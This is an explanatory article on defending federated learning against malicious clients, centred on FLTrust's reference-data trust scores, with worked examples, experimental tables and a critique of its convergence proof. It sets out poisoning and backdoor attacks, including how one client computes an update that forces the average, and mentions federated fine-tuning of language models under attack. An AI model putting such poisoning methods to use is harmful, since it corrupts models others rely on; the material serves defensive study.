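# Trusted Reference Data as a Defence in Federated Learning When Many Clients Are Malicious

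## Federated learning and the problem of a malicious majority

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, whether on phones, in hospitals or in banks. Each participant trains on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which merges the results into a shared model. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google uses the method for next-word prediction in its Android keyboard, WeBank uses it to predict credit risk, and more than ten pharmaceutical companies use it for drug discovery.

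Federated learning is attractive because data owners never hand over their raw data, but this also means the server cannot check whether a participant's result came from honest training. The usual defences compare participants' results with one another, and they fail once half of the participants are hostile. Other defences give the server a small trusted dataset, so that it can compare each result with a reference that no participant supplied.

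### One round of training

A client is a participant that trains on its own data and sends the result to the server. At the start of each training round, the server sends the current model, a list of parameters $w$, to some or all clients. Client $i$ starts from $w$ and trains on its local dataset $D_i$ by stochastic gradient descent, a series of small adjustments that lower the model's error on sampled examples. It ends with parameters $w_i$ and returns the update $g_i = w_i - w$. The server uses an aggregation rule to combine the $n$ updates into a single vector $g$, then moves the model to $w + \alpha g$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

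The standard aggregation rule where nobody attacks is FedAvg, which Google developed. It averages the updates and weights each client by its number of training examples:

$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i|}{N}\, g_i$$

Here $N$ is the total number of examples across all clients, so a client with 2,000 examples counts twice as much as a client with 1,000. Much of the theory treats a simpler variant in which each client sends one gradient (the direction in which its error rises fastest) instead of the result of several training steps. In both variants, the server must merge $n$ vectors, some of which may be false.

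Honest clients also send different updates because their data differ. If one phone's owner types mostly in Spanish and another's types mostly about football, their updates pull the model in different directions. Client datasets with different distributions are called skewed client data, or non-IID (not "independent and identically distributed") in the literature. Skew is normal in federated learning, and it makes a false update harder to recognise.

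### Malicious clients and what they attempt

A malicious client is one that an attacker controls. The attacker may have registered a fake client or broken into a genuine device, and the client can send any vector. If $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, the malicious share is $p = f/n$. Papers often call such clients Byzantine. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (Yang, Gang and Bajwa, 2019) describes the 1982 puzzle behind the name, in which the generals of a Byzantine army must agree on a plan while traitors among them pass false messages.

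In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to raise the model's error on all inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker makes the model give a chosen answer on chosen inputs, such as every image that carries a certain small logo. The model's answers on other inputs stay the same, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the attack. The attack success rate is the fraction of the chosen inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer.

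A malicious client can tamper with its training data or directly with the update it sends. In a label-flipping attack, it changes the labels of its training examples and then trains as usual. In the Scaling attack, a backdoor attack, it adds examples that carry a trigger, such as a logo, and the attacker's chosen label. It then trains on them and multiplies the resulting update by a factor much larger than 1 so that the honest updates do not dilute it. Tampering with the update is more general, because a client can always compute the update that false data would have produced and send that. Theorists usually assume that the attacker knows the honest clients' updates and the server's program. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) assumes that the attacker also knows the server's random numbers. An attack that exploits knowledge of the defence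 in use is called an adaptive attack.

A plain average gives no protection against even one malicious client. Suppose five clients have equally large datasets and the model has two parameters. Four honest clients send (1.0, 2.0), (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8) and (0.8, 2.2), which add up to (4, 8) and average (1, 2). The fifth client is malicious and wants the overall average to be (−3, −6), three times as large as the honest average and in the opposite direction. It multiplies the desired result by five, subtracts the honest sum, and sends (−15, −30) − (4, 8) = (−19, −38). The server adds up the five vectors, divides by five and gets (−3, −6).

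Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove the general result that a single client can make the weighted sum of updates equal any vector, whatever fixed non-zero weights the server uses. Adding honest clients only forces the attacker to send a longer vector. This crude attack is easy to notice because the update is so large, but Yang and colleagues point to subtler attacks that avoid sending such a large update.

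### Rules that compare clients with one another

Robust aggregation rules replace the average with a statistic that a few extreme vectors cannot shift far. The simplest is the median. For each parameter, the server sorts the $n$ values and takes the middle one. In the example, the values for the first parameter are −19, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, so the median is 1.0, and for the second parameter it is 2.0. The malicious client could send a vector a million times longer without changing either median. The median tolerates any malicious share below one half because, if more than half of the values lie in some interval, the middle value lies there too. Chen and colleagues also use this majority property, in a version for whole vectors.

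The trimmed mean also handles each parameter separately. The server discards the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values and averages the remaining $n - 2k$. With $k = 1$, the example gives about (0.93, 1.93), close to the honest average of (1.0, 2.0). To protect the average, $k$ must be at least $f$, and some values must remain after trimming, so the trimmed mean also requires a malicious share below one half.

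Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one client's whole update vector. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours among the other updates, then uses the update with the smallest sum. With $f = 1$ in the example, each sum covers two neighbours. The sum is 0.08 for (1.0, 2.0) and almost 4,000 for the malicious vector, so Krum returns (1.0, 2.0). The restriction to near neighbours is essential because two colluding clients could defeat a rule that summed the distances to all updates. One would send a remote vector that shifts the centre of the whole group, and the other would send that shifted centre, which would have the smallest sum.

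Krum's guarantee requires $n > 2f + 2$, which allows 48 malicious clients out of 100, while the median allows 49. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) shows that a slight change to Krum relaxes the condition to $f < n/2$.

These tolerances mark where a guarantee exists at all. They do not mean that a rule works as well at 49% as at 10%. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, grade a rule by a coefficient $\kappa$. Whatever the malicious clients send, the squared distance between the rule's output and the average honest update stays within $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. No rule can have a $\kappa$ below

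$$\frac{f}{n - 2f}$$

With 100 clients, this floor is 0.125 for 10 malicious clients, 2 for 40, and 24.5 for 49. At 50, the denominator is zero. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, derive the same floor for a sharper version of the coefficient and improve the known upper bound for Krum to roughly $5.8\,(n-f)/(n-2f)$. They also give what they describe as the first robustness proof for MultiKrum, a variant popular in practice that averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Its bound also has $n - 2f$ in the denominator, so protection weakens well before half the clients are malicious.

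Since $\kappa$ multiplies the variance among honest updates, skewed client data increases the error that the guarantee permits. It also makes malicious updates harder to distinguish from those of honest clients with unusual data. Allouah and colleagues cite a lower bound for any algorithm. With $f$ malicious clients, the remaining error is at least of the order of $(f/n)\,G^2$, where $G^2$ measures how far honest gradients scatter around their average, and further training does not remove it. Attackers can exploit this margin in practice. In one experiment by Cao and colleagues on images of handwritten digits, an attack tailored to Krum raised the error of the Krum-trained model from 0.10 to 0.90, the same as random guessing among ten digits.

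### Why the limit lies at one half

No formula that uses only the clients' updates can guarantee a correct answer when half the clients are malicious. Suppose that 50 of 100 clients send updates that fit one underlying pattern, and the other 50 send updates that fit a different one. Either group could be honest, with the other having invented its data. The server receives the same 100 vectors in both cases, so any fixed formula returns the same answer. If the two correct answers are far enough apart, the server's answer is wrong in at least one case.

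*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) proves that with two clients, one of them malicious, the server cannot guarantee an output within a distance $\epsilon$ of the minimum of the honest client's cost function. Let $\epsilon = 1$, and let client 1's cost function have its minimum at 0. Client 2's cost function is the same but shifted by 2.5 (any shift above $2\epsilon$ will do). If client 1 is honest, the output must lie between −1 and 1. If client 2 is honest, it must lie between 1.5 and 3.5. The server cannot tell which client is honest, and no number satisfies both conditions. The argument extends to any $n$ clients of which $f \geq n/2$ are malicious.

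The proof covers deterministic rules, but randomising the rule does not help much. The two intervals do not overlap, so the probabilities that the server's output falls in each add up to at most one. In at least one of the two cases, the server is therefore right at most half of the time.

An attacker who controls more than half of the clients no longer needs a tie. If three of the five clients in the earlier example are malicious and all send (−3, −6), the median is (−3, −6). A trimmed mean cannot discard three values from each end when there are only five, and Krum with $f = 3$ would add up the distances to zero neighbours. A malicious majority can behave like an honest majority with different data.

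The limit depends on what the honest side can rely on, though. In the original puzzle the generals have no trusted coordinator, and no method works unless more than two-thirds of them are loyal. Federated learning normally assumes a trustworthy server that collects every message, which raises the tolerable malicious share from below one third to below one half. By the symmetry argument, the server can go beyond that only if it has information that did not come from the clients.

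### What a reference dataset adds

A reference dataset is a small, clean set of examples of the learning task that the server's operator collects and keeps. Cao and colleagues call it the root dataset. In every round, the server trains on it as a client would and obtains its own update, the reference update $g_0$. When 50 clients are honest and 50 are malicious, $g_0$ will normally resemble the updates of one group more than those of the other, which breaks the tie. This would work just as well with 20 honest clients and 80 malicious ones, because the comparison doesn't depend on how many clients are in each group.

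A common way to measure the resemblance is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(g_i, g_0) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_0}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose the reference update in the two-parameter example is (0.9, 2.3), a little off the honest average because the server has few examples. Its cosine similarity is about 0.996 with the honest update (1.0, 2.0) and about −0.996 with the malicious update (−3, −6), so even a noisy reference separates the two easily. But (100, 200) would have the same similarity as (1.0, 2.0), so a defence that relies on cosine similarity has to limit the length of updates separately. FLTrust, the defence that Cao and colleagues propose, limits their length and turns each client's similarity into a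 weight called a trust score.

In ordinary federated learning, the server has no reliable vector to use as $g_0$. For this reason, Allouah and colleagues rule out for their own setting a method designed for networks without a server, in which each honest participant judges the others' vectors by their distance from its own. A reference dataset gives the server a reliable vector for making this comparison.

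The survey by Yang and colleagues hints that trusted reference data could reduce the number of honest clients a defence needs. With $f$ malicious clients, the median and the trimmed mean need at least $2f + 1$ clients in total. Zeno, which scores each client's gradient against the server's estimate of the true gradient, needs only $f + 1$, so one honest client is enough. However, the survey lists these figures as conditions for the methods to be well-posed, which doesn't guarantee a good model, and Zeno's convergence bound keeps a constant error term. RSA has the same $f + 1$ requirement in the survey, also with a constant error, even though it uses no trusted estimate.

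A server with a large, representative dataset of its own should train on that data and ignore the clients. Reference-based defences are meant for servers whose trusted data is too scarce to train a good model but sufficient to estimate roughly the direction of a good update. Cao and colleagues work with fewer than 100 examples.

### The usual assumptions

Nearly all of this work assumes an honest server. Blanchard and colleagues note that an operator could replicate the server to guard against its failure, but these models do not cover a dishonest server. A reference-based defence also needs clean reference data. An attacker who can tamper with that data can shift $g_0$ and so choose which group of clients the server trusts, without controlling many clients.

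A rule that scores each update against $g_0$ can work without the common assumption that the server knows an upper bound on the number of malicious clients. Krum and the trimmed mean need this bound as an input. Chen and colleagues suppose that the server can estimate it from past failures, but these are a poor guide when an attacker can add fake clients at will.

The server must also see each client's update separately to compare it with $g_0$. This conflicts with secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols that reveal only the sum of the updates, so that the server cannot infer a client's private data from an individual update. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) builds a robust rule of the Krum type into a secure aggregation scheme, but Krum requires more than $2f + 2$ clients in total and so still assumes an honest majority.

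## How FLTrust weights client updates

FLTrust weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches that of the reference update, and rescales all updates to the same length before averaging them. A malicious client therefore gains no influence by sending a longer update, and its weight falls as its update points further away from the reference. The formula also determines how much influence malicious clients can have for any fraction of clients that are malicious, including more than half.

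### The rule, step by step

While the clients train, the server computes the reference update $g_0$ on its reference dataset $D_0$, using the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps as the clients.

$g_0$ is recomputed in every round, so the reference changes as the model learns. FLTrust keeps no record of a client's past behaviour. A client that sent a harmful update in round 10 gets full weight in round 11 if its new update points in the same direction as the new $g_0$.

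The server then gives each update a trust score:

$$t_i = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(g_i, g_0)\bigr)$$

An update that points in the same direction as $g_0$ scores 1, one 60 degrees away scores 0.5, and one 90 degrees or more away scores 0. Cao and colleagues call the clipping at zero ReLU, after the neural network function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The score falls slowly at small angles, so an honest client whose unusual data turn its update 25 degrees away from $g_0$ still scores 0.91.

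Next the server rescales every update to the length of $g_0$:

$$\bar g_i = \frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\, g_i$$

This rescaling shortens long updates and lengthens short ones. Cao and colleagues lengthen short updates because they expect these to come mostly from honest clients, whose influence then grows relative to the attacker's.

Finally, the server averages the rescaled updates with the trust scores as weights and moves the model:

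$$g = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i\, \bar g_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i}, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha g$$

FLTrust does not use dataset sizes, which set the weights in FedAvg. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) point out in *Federated Art Chase* that a client's influence depends only on the direction of its update. A malicious client therefore cannot gain weight by claiming to hold more data.

The server uses the reference update $g_0$ only to compute the clients' scores and to set the common length of their updates, and leaves it out of the average. Cao and colleagues advise against including $g_0$ as one more client's update with a perfect score of 1, because it would then carry more weight than any honest client's update even though the reference dataset is small and may be unrepresentative.

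The formula is undefined when every score is zero, because it then divides zero by zero. In that case, Perifanis and Pavlidis have the server apply $g_0$ instead. They never needed this fallback in their experiments, since all ten clients had a positive score in every round.

As long as at least one score is positive, the combined update $g$ is never longer than $g_0$ and is always less than 90° away from it in direction, no matter how many clients are malicious. The length is limited because $g$ is a weighted average of vectors as long as $g_0$, and the angle is limited because the average includes only updates with a positive cosine similarity to $g_0$. The convergence theorem for FLTrust uses both properties.

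### A worked example

Suppose a model has two parameters, the reference update is $g_0 = (2, 0)$, with length 2, and two of the four clients are malicious. One malicious client sends an update that points directly opposite the reference, and the other sends a long vector almost at a right angle to it.

| Client | Update | Cosine with $g_0$ | Trust score | Rescaled update | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
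| Honest | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.707 | 0.707 | (1.41, 1.41) | 42.8% |
| Honest | (2, −1) | 0.894 | 0.894 | (1.79, −0.89) | 54.2% |
| Malicious | (−10, 0) | −1 | 0 | (−2, 0) | 0% |
| Malicious | (1, −20) | 0.050 | 0.050 | (0.10, −2.00) | 3.0% |

The scores add up to 1.651. The weighted sum of the rescaled updates is (2.605, 0.100), so

$$g = \frac{(2.605,\ 0.100)}{1.651} \approx (1.58,\ 0.06)$$

The plain mean of the four updates is (−1.375, −4.875), which moves the first parameter in the wrong direction and the second far from where either honest update would put it. The mean of the two honest updates is (1.75, 0.25), so FLTrust's result is close to the update the server would have applied without the attack, even though half the clients are malicious.

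The update (1, −20) shows why the server needs both the score and the rescaling. Its cosine is slightly positive, so clipping does not remove it. If the server used scores without rescaling, the result would be (1.76, −0.50). If the client then sent a vector a hundred times longer, (100, −2000), its score would stay at 0.050, but the result would be about (4.7, −60.4). With rescaling, both vectors have the same effect.

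### What happens without each step

Cao and colleagues tested variants of FLTrust that lack one step or add the server's own update. They used a dataset they call MNIST-0.5, which divides 60,000 training images of handwritten digits among 100 clients in ten groups. An image goes with probability 0.5 to the group that matches its digit and otherwise to one of the other nine, so each client sees far more of one digit than of any other. Twenty clients are malicious, and the server holds 100 reference images. In each of 2,000 rounds, every client runs one training step on 32 images and sends the result.

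The label-flipping clients relabel digit $l$ as $9 - l$. The Krum and Trim attacks, which come from earlier work, use malicious updates chosen to push the combined update as far backwards as possible. The Krum attack targets servers that use Krum, and the Trim attack targets servers that use the trimmed mean or median. The adaptive attack has the same aim but uses FLTrust's formula to calculate the malicious updates. The attacker knows $g_0$ and every honest update. Starting from the Trim attack's vectors, the attacker tries small random changes to each one and adjusts the vector according to how each change affects the combined update.

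The figures are error rates on test images, and 0.90 is no better than guessing. For the Scaling attack, the attack success rate is listed after the error rate.

| Variant | No attack | Label flipping | Krum attack | Trim attack | Scaling attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.00 | 0.06 |
| No clipping at zero | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 / 0.08 | 0.90 |
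| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.94 / 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Only long updates rescaled | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Server's own update joins the average | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 / 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Reference data alone | 0.21 | – | – | – | – | – |

Removing the clipping ruins the model under every attack and raises the error to 0.28 even when nobody attacks. The worked example suggests why. Without clipping, the update (−10, 0) has a score of −1. This negative score turns the rescaled vector (−2, 0) into (2, 0) in the weighted sum, which looks harmless, but it also reduces the sum of the scores, by which the weighted sum is divided, from 1.651 to 0.651. The result becomes (7.07, 0.15), more than four times too long. If a second malicious client sends the same update, the sum of the scores is −0.349 and the result is about (−19.0, −0.3), a huge step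 backwards. Honest updates can also have negative cosines when each comes from only 32 images, which may explain why the error rises even without an attack.

Rescaling makes little difference except against the Scaling attack, where the error without it is 0.94. In this test the malicious clients multiply their updates by 100, the number of clients. The attack success rate is only 0.08, so the attack ruins the model's accuracy without planting the intended backdoor. The error of 0.06 under the adaptive attack is weak evidence that the server could do without rescaling. The attack gives its vectors the length of $g_0$ because extra length gains nothing against the full rule. An attacker who knew that the server had stopped rescaling would send longer vectors.

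The evidence for lengthening short updates is much weaker. A server that shortens long updates and leaves short ones alone has an error of 0.06 throughout, at most 0.01 higher than with the full rule. The table doesn't show how much the error varies between repeated runs, so a difference this small may be noise.

Training on the 100 reference images alone gives an error of 0.21, against 0.05 or 0.06 for FLTrust, so the clients' updates improve the model considerably even when a fifth of the clients are malicious. Including the server's own update in the average with a trust score of 1 raises the error from 0.05 to 0.07 without an attack and to 0.94 under the adaptive attack. Cao and colleagues attribute these increases to the small size of the reference dataset. That is consistent with the rise to 0.07 but hardly explains the rise to 0.94. Adding a clean update in the direction of $g_0$ should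 make it harder to push the model the opposite way, and training on the server's updates alone gives an error of only 0.21.

All of these figures come from one dataset and one share of malicious clients. In *FoggyTrust*, Rassou and Gonzalez (2026) built on the official FLTrust code but could not reproduce the accuracy that Cao and colleagues report on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They suspect an undisclosed starting point or preprocessing step. Differences of one or two hundredths are therefore weak evidence, but a jump from 0.05 to 0.90 is large enough to take seriously. The formula's arithmetic also shows, independently of these results, why clipping and rescaling are necessary.

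### How much weight malicious clients receive

Suppose that every malicious client has trust score $c$ and every honest client has trust score $h$. Among $n$ clients, the $pn$ malicious ones have a total score of $pnc$ and the honest ones a total of $(1-p)nh$. The number of clients cancels, so the malicious clients' share of the weight is

$$W = \frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)h}$$

If malicious and honest clients score equally, the malicious clients' share of the total weight, $W$, equals their share of the clients, $p$, so the scores do not reduce their influence. If half of the clients are malicious and score half as much as honest ones, they hold one third of the weight. If malicious clients score more than honest ones, $W$ is greater than $p$.

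Malicious clients hold most of the weight once $c/h$ exceeds $(1-p)/p$. Their scores must be more than four times those of honest clients when 20% of clients are malicious, but only slightly higher at 50% and just over one ninth as high at 90%.

Perifanis and Pavlidis publish the scores, averaged over 50 rounds, from a run of FLTrust with ten clients. Their model recognises sketches and had already reached 97.5% accuracy in central training, so the clients only adjust its last layer, which has 12,810 parameters. The server holds 1,000 reference images. Malicious clients either relabel circles as donuts or plant a backdoor by adding a small white pattern to some of their images, but otherwise train as instructed.

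| Attack | Malicious share | Honest score | Malicious score | Malicious weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 10% | 0.387 | 0.234 | 6.3% |
| Label flipping | 30% | 0.413 | 0.227 | 19.0% |
| Label flipping | 50% | 0.429 | 0.285 | 39.8% |
| Backdoor | 10% | 0.385 | 0.187 | 5.1% |
| Backdoor | 30% | 0.419 | 0.219 | 18.2% |
| Backdoor | 50% | 0.429 | 0.159 | 26.6% |

Putting the average scores into the formula gives the same weights to within half a percentage point, but this does not independently confirm them, because Perifanis and Pavlidis calculate the weights from the scores in the same way each round. Malicious clients' scores were about 40% to 70% of honest clients' scores, so FLTrust reduced their weight but never excluded them. With half of the clients planting the backdoor, the attack success rate fell from 31.3% under FedAvg to 4.0% under FLTrust. This drop is much larger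 than the drop in the malicious clients' weight, and Perifanis and Pavlidis infer that rescaling also contributed.

These malicious clients made no attempt to raise their scores. In other settings, the gap between honest and malicious clients can disappear. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) tracks the weights of five honest and two malicious clients that fine-tune language models on news articles. Under FLTrust, the malicious clients' weights fluctuate and overlap with the honest clients' weights, most clearly with Llama-3.2. If both groups have the same average score, the two malicious clients hold 29% of the total weight, as they would in an unweighted average.

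A malicious client can also outscore honest ones. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) describes an attacker who trains an honest model and then makes the last layer of the malicious update resemble it. FLTrust gave the malicious updates more weight than the honest ones, most of which received no weight. But the backdoor was weak because the attacker had given up much of the harmful content to get a high score.

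The further an attacker's update turns from the direction of $g_0$, the lower its score. Copying that direction earns the maximum score of 1, but the update then pushes the model in the same direction as the reference data would. To choose its score precisely, an attacker must also know $g_0$, which an attacker outside the server would normally have to estimate. *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) adapts FLTrust to networks without a server by making the reference dataset public, so every participant, including malicious ones, can compute $g_0$.

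### How far malicious clients can hold the model back

The damage from malicious clients does not depend on their weight alone. The calculation below shows how much they can reduce movement along $g_0$. It follows from the published rule but is not a result that Cao and colleagues report.

A rescaled update with score $t_i$ reaches a distance $t_i\|g_0\|$ along the reference direction, because its score is the cosine of its angle to $g_0$. It also has weight $t_i$ in the average. The score therefore counts twice, and the movement of the combined update along $g_0$, as a fraction of the length of $g_0$, is

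$$M = \frac{\sum_i t_i^2}{\sum_i t_i}$$

In the worked example this is 1.302/1.651, or 0.79. Multiplied by the length 2, it gives the 1.58 found above.

The attacker wants to make $M$ small. For any given total of malicious scores, the sum of their squares is smallest when all of them are equal, so the attacker does best to give all its clients the same score $c$. If all honest clients score $h$, then

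$$M(c) = \frac{pc^2 + (1-p)h^2}{pc + (1-p)h}$$

With $c = 0$, the server ignores the malicious clients and $M = h$. With $c = h$, they push along $g_0$ as strongly as honest clients do, and $M$ is again $h$. Between these values, the malicious clients have enough weight to dilute the honest updates while adding little forward movement of their own. The minimum lies where the derivative of $M$ is zero, which requires

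$$2c\,\bigl(pc + (1-p)h\bigr) = pc^2 + (1-p)h^2$$

Dividing both sides by the bracket shows that $M = 2c$ at this point. Rearranging the equation gives

$$pc^2 + 2(1-p)hc - (1-p)h^2 = 0$$

With $s = \sqrt{1-p}$, the positive solution is $c = hs/(1+s)$. The least movement along $g_0$ that malicious clients can leave is therefore

$$M_{\min} = \frac{2hs}{1+s}$$

With the same $c$, the formula for $W$ gives the malicious clients a share $1 - s$ of the weight, which is less than $p$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1.

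| Malicious share $p$ | Most obstructive score $c$ | Malicious weight | Least movement along $g_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0% | $h$ |
| 0.20 | $0.47h$ | 11% | $0.94h$ |
| 0.49 | $0.42h$ | 29% | $0.83h$ |
| 0.50 | $0.41h$ | 29% | $0.83h$ |
| 0.51 | $0.41h$ | 30% | $0.82h$ |
| 0.80 | $0.31h$ | 55% | $0.62h$ |
| 0.90 | $0.24h$ | 68% | $0.48h$ |
| 0.99 | $0.09h$ | 90% | $0.18h$ |
| 1 | towards 0 | 100% | 0 |

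The model's movement along $g_0$ falls smoothly as the share of malicious clients rises from 49% to 51%, whereas the error bounds for rules that only compare clients with one another grow without limit as the share approaches 50%. Even with 90% malicious clients, the model keeps almost half of its movement along $g_0$. The decline is steepest as the share nears 100%, and with no honest clients left, the attacker can bring the movement arbitrarily close to zero.

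In the backdoor run of Perifanis and Pavlidis with 50% malicious clients, the malicious clients' average score was very close to the one that would slow training most, although they were not trying to slow it. With $h = 0.429$, that score would be 0.178, and the malicious clients averaged 0.159. On these averages, the movement is 0.356 of the length of $g_0$, compared with 0.429 without the malicious clients.

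The derivation assumes that all honest clients have the same score. If their scores differ, $h$ can stand for the average, with clients whose updates the server clips counted as zero. The formula then gives a lower bound on $M$, because the average of the squared scores is never smaller than the square of the average.

A more serious limitation is that movement along $g_0$ need not lower the true loss, the model's error measure over the whole task. The reference update comes from a few examples and only approximates the best direction. The combined update also has a sideways part, at right angles to $g_0$, where malicious clients are much freer. If they all send the same vector with score $c$, they move the model sideways by

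$$\frac{pc\sqrt{1-c^2}}{pc + (1-p)h}$$

times the length of $g_0$, apart from whatever the honest clients add or cancel. For $h = 0.4$ and the attacker's best choice of $c$, this is about 0.22 at a malicious share of 20%, 0.48 at 50% and 0.83 at 90%. At 50%, the attacker's best sideways push is about as large as the forward movement that remains. The sideways push also grows without a break at one half.

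Depending on the task, movement in a direction that the reference data do not test may leave the model's answers unchanged or create a backdoor. When Perifanis and Pavlidis made all ten clients malicious, the backdoor updates had an average score of 0.25, because 80% of each client's training images were clean. The model moved forward along $g_0$ in every round and kept an accuracy of 96.5% on ordinary images, but the backdoor worked on 50.2% of the images that carried its trigger pattern.

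### The size of honest scores

Both $W$ and $M_{\min}$ depend on $h$, which varies widely between systems. Perifanis and Pavlidis measured average honest scores between 0.38 and 0.43. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* gave the server 100 reference examples and found that most updates, including honest ones, received weights between 0.001 and 0.03. It concludes that FLTrust slows training. These weights are probably raw trust scores, since they are too small to add up to one. If all scores are low, the movement along $g_0$ is smaller, but this does not by itself change any client's share, because the server divides by the total score. At a malicious share of 50%, the minimum movement is about 0.33 of the reference length for $h = 0.4$ and 0.025 for $h = 0.03$.

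When honest clients have low scores, malicious clients can also gain weight more easily. If honest clients score 0.01 and malicious clients score 0.1, the malicious clients hold 53% of the weight even if they make up only 10% of all clients. A score of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees from $g_0$, so the attacker can choose the direction of its updates almost freely.

Several things can lower $h$. Rassou and Gonzalez note that FLTrust may distrust honest clients whose data differ from the reference dataset. $h$ may also fall late in training. *Secure-CHG* (2026) argues that once a model has nearly converged, the average update shrinks towards random noise, and about half of the honest updates then have a negative cosine with it. This argument concerns similarity to the average client update, but it probably applies to $g_0$ too, because once the model fits the reference examples,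 $g_0$ reflects little more than the peculiarities of the latest batch. Perifanis and Pavlidis saw honest scores near 0.4 with a model that was accurate from the start, but they had deliberately given the clients images that were difficult for the model, so it still had something to learn.

Halving the honest clients' score halves $M_{\min}$, the least movement along $g_0$ that malicious clients can leave. Raising the malicious share from zero to 89% has the same effect. If honest clients score 0.4 and 89% of all clients are malicious, the server therefore keeps at least as much movement along $g_0$ as it would if every client were honest but scored only 0.2.

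## What has been proved for a malicious majority

FLTrust keeps moving the model along $g_0$ even when most clients are malicious, but a model that moves this way in every round can still end up far from the best parameters. A guarantee therefore has to bound its final distance from them. Cao and colleagues state such a bound for any number of malicious clients, but one step of their proof fails, and a two-parameter example contradicts the claim when every client is malicious. Other researchers bound the error by different means, but their bounds either are no better than what the server could achieve with its reference dataset alone or require a very large number of clients.

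### The theorem for FLTrust

Let $F(w)$ be the true loss, averaged over the whole data distribution, and $w^*$ the model that minimises it. Cao and colleagues assume that $F$ is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. Its curvature is at least $\mu$ and at most $L$. Neural networks, including those in their experiments, do not satisfy this assumption.

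They also assume that each client takes one training step per round, so its update is a gradient with the sign reversed. They assume that the clients' data and the reference data are independent samples from the same distribution, which rules out skewed client data. Two more technical assumptions are that gradients of single examples rarely lie far from their mean and that the model stays inside a bounded region.

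Under these assumptions, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the model $w^t$ after $t$ rounds satisfies

$$\|w^t - w^*\| \le (1-\rho)^t\,\|w^0 - w^*\| + \frac{12\alpha\Delta_1}{\rho}$$

where

$$1-\rho = \sqrt{1-\frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + 24\alpha\Delta_2 + 2\alpha L$$

If $1-\rho$ lies between 0 and 1, the first term shrinks in every round and only the second remains. $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ measure how far the reference gradient can be from the true one. For $d$ parameters and $|D_0|$ reference examples,

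$$\Delta_1 = \sigma_1\sqrt{\frac{2\,\bigl(d\log 6 + \log(3/\delta)\bigr)}{|D_0|}}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the spread of single-example gradients in any one direction. $\Delta_2$ has a similar form with extra logarithms. The error therefore grows roughly as $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$. For the 12,810 parameters that Perifanis and Pavlidis train, $\Delta_1$ is about $6.8\,\sigma_1$ with 1,000 reference images and about $21\,\sigma_1$ with 100.

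The factor $d$ comes from an argument that Cao and colleagues adopted from Chen and colleagues. The model in round 10 depends on the reference data and on what the attackers sent in rounds 1 to 9, so the bound on the gradient error has to hold for all models at once, not just one fixed model. The proof lays a fine grid over the bounded region, bounds the error at each grid point and adds up the failure probabilities. The number of grid points grows exponentially with $d$, and the logarithm of that number appears under the square root in the bound, so $d$ does too.

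The honest clients' data do not appear in the bound. Even if the theorem were correct, it would not show that the clients help. The same calculation for a server that ignores the clients and follows $g_0$ gives $8\alpha\Delta_2$ in place of $24\alpha\Delta_2$, $4\alpha\Delta_1$ in place of $12\alpha\Delta_1$, and no $2\alpha L$ term.

### Where the proof fails

The proof splits each round into three parts. First, a step along the exact gradient would bring the model closer to $w^*$. With the step size $\alpha = \mu/(2L^2)$, it multiplies the distance by at most $\sqrt{1-\mu^2/(4L^2)}$. Second, the reference gradient differs from the true one by a limited amount. Third, the combined gradient $g$ satisfies, whatever the malicious clients send,

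$$\|g - \nabla F(w)\| \le 3\,\|g_0 - \nabla F(w)\| + 2\,\|\nabla F(w)\|$$

(In the proof, $g$ and $g_0$ are gradients, so the model moves against them.) The last term adds $2\alpha L$ to the factor by which the distance changes. At the proof's own step size, $2\alpha L$ equals $\mu/L$. Even with a perfect reference gradient, the factor is then

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + \frac{\mu}{L}$$

This factor is always greater than 1. The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is at least the number itself, so the factor is at least $1 + \mu/L - \mu^2/(4L^2)$, which exceeds 1 because $\mu \le L$. The factor is 1.87 for $\mu/L = 1$ and 1.10 for $\mu/L = 0.1$. The theorem's condition for a limit, $|1-\rho|<1$, can therefore never hold. Since $\rho$ is negative, the supposed limit $12\alpha\Delta_1/\rho$ would also be a negative distance.

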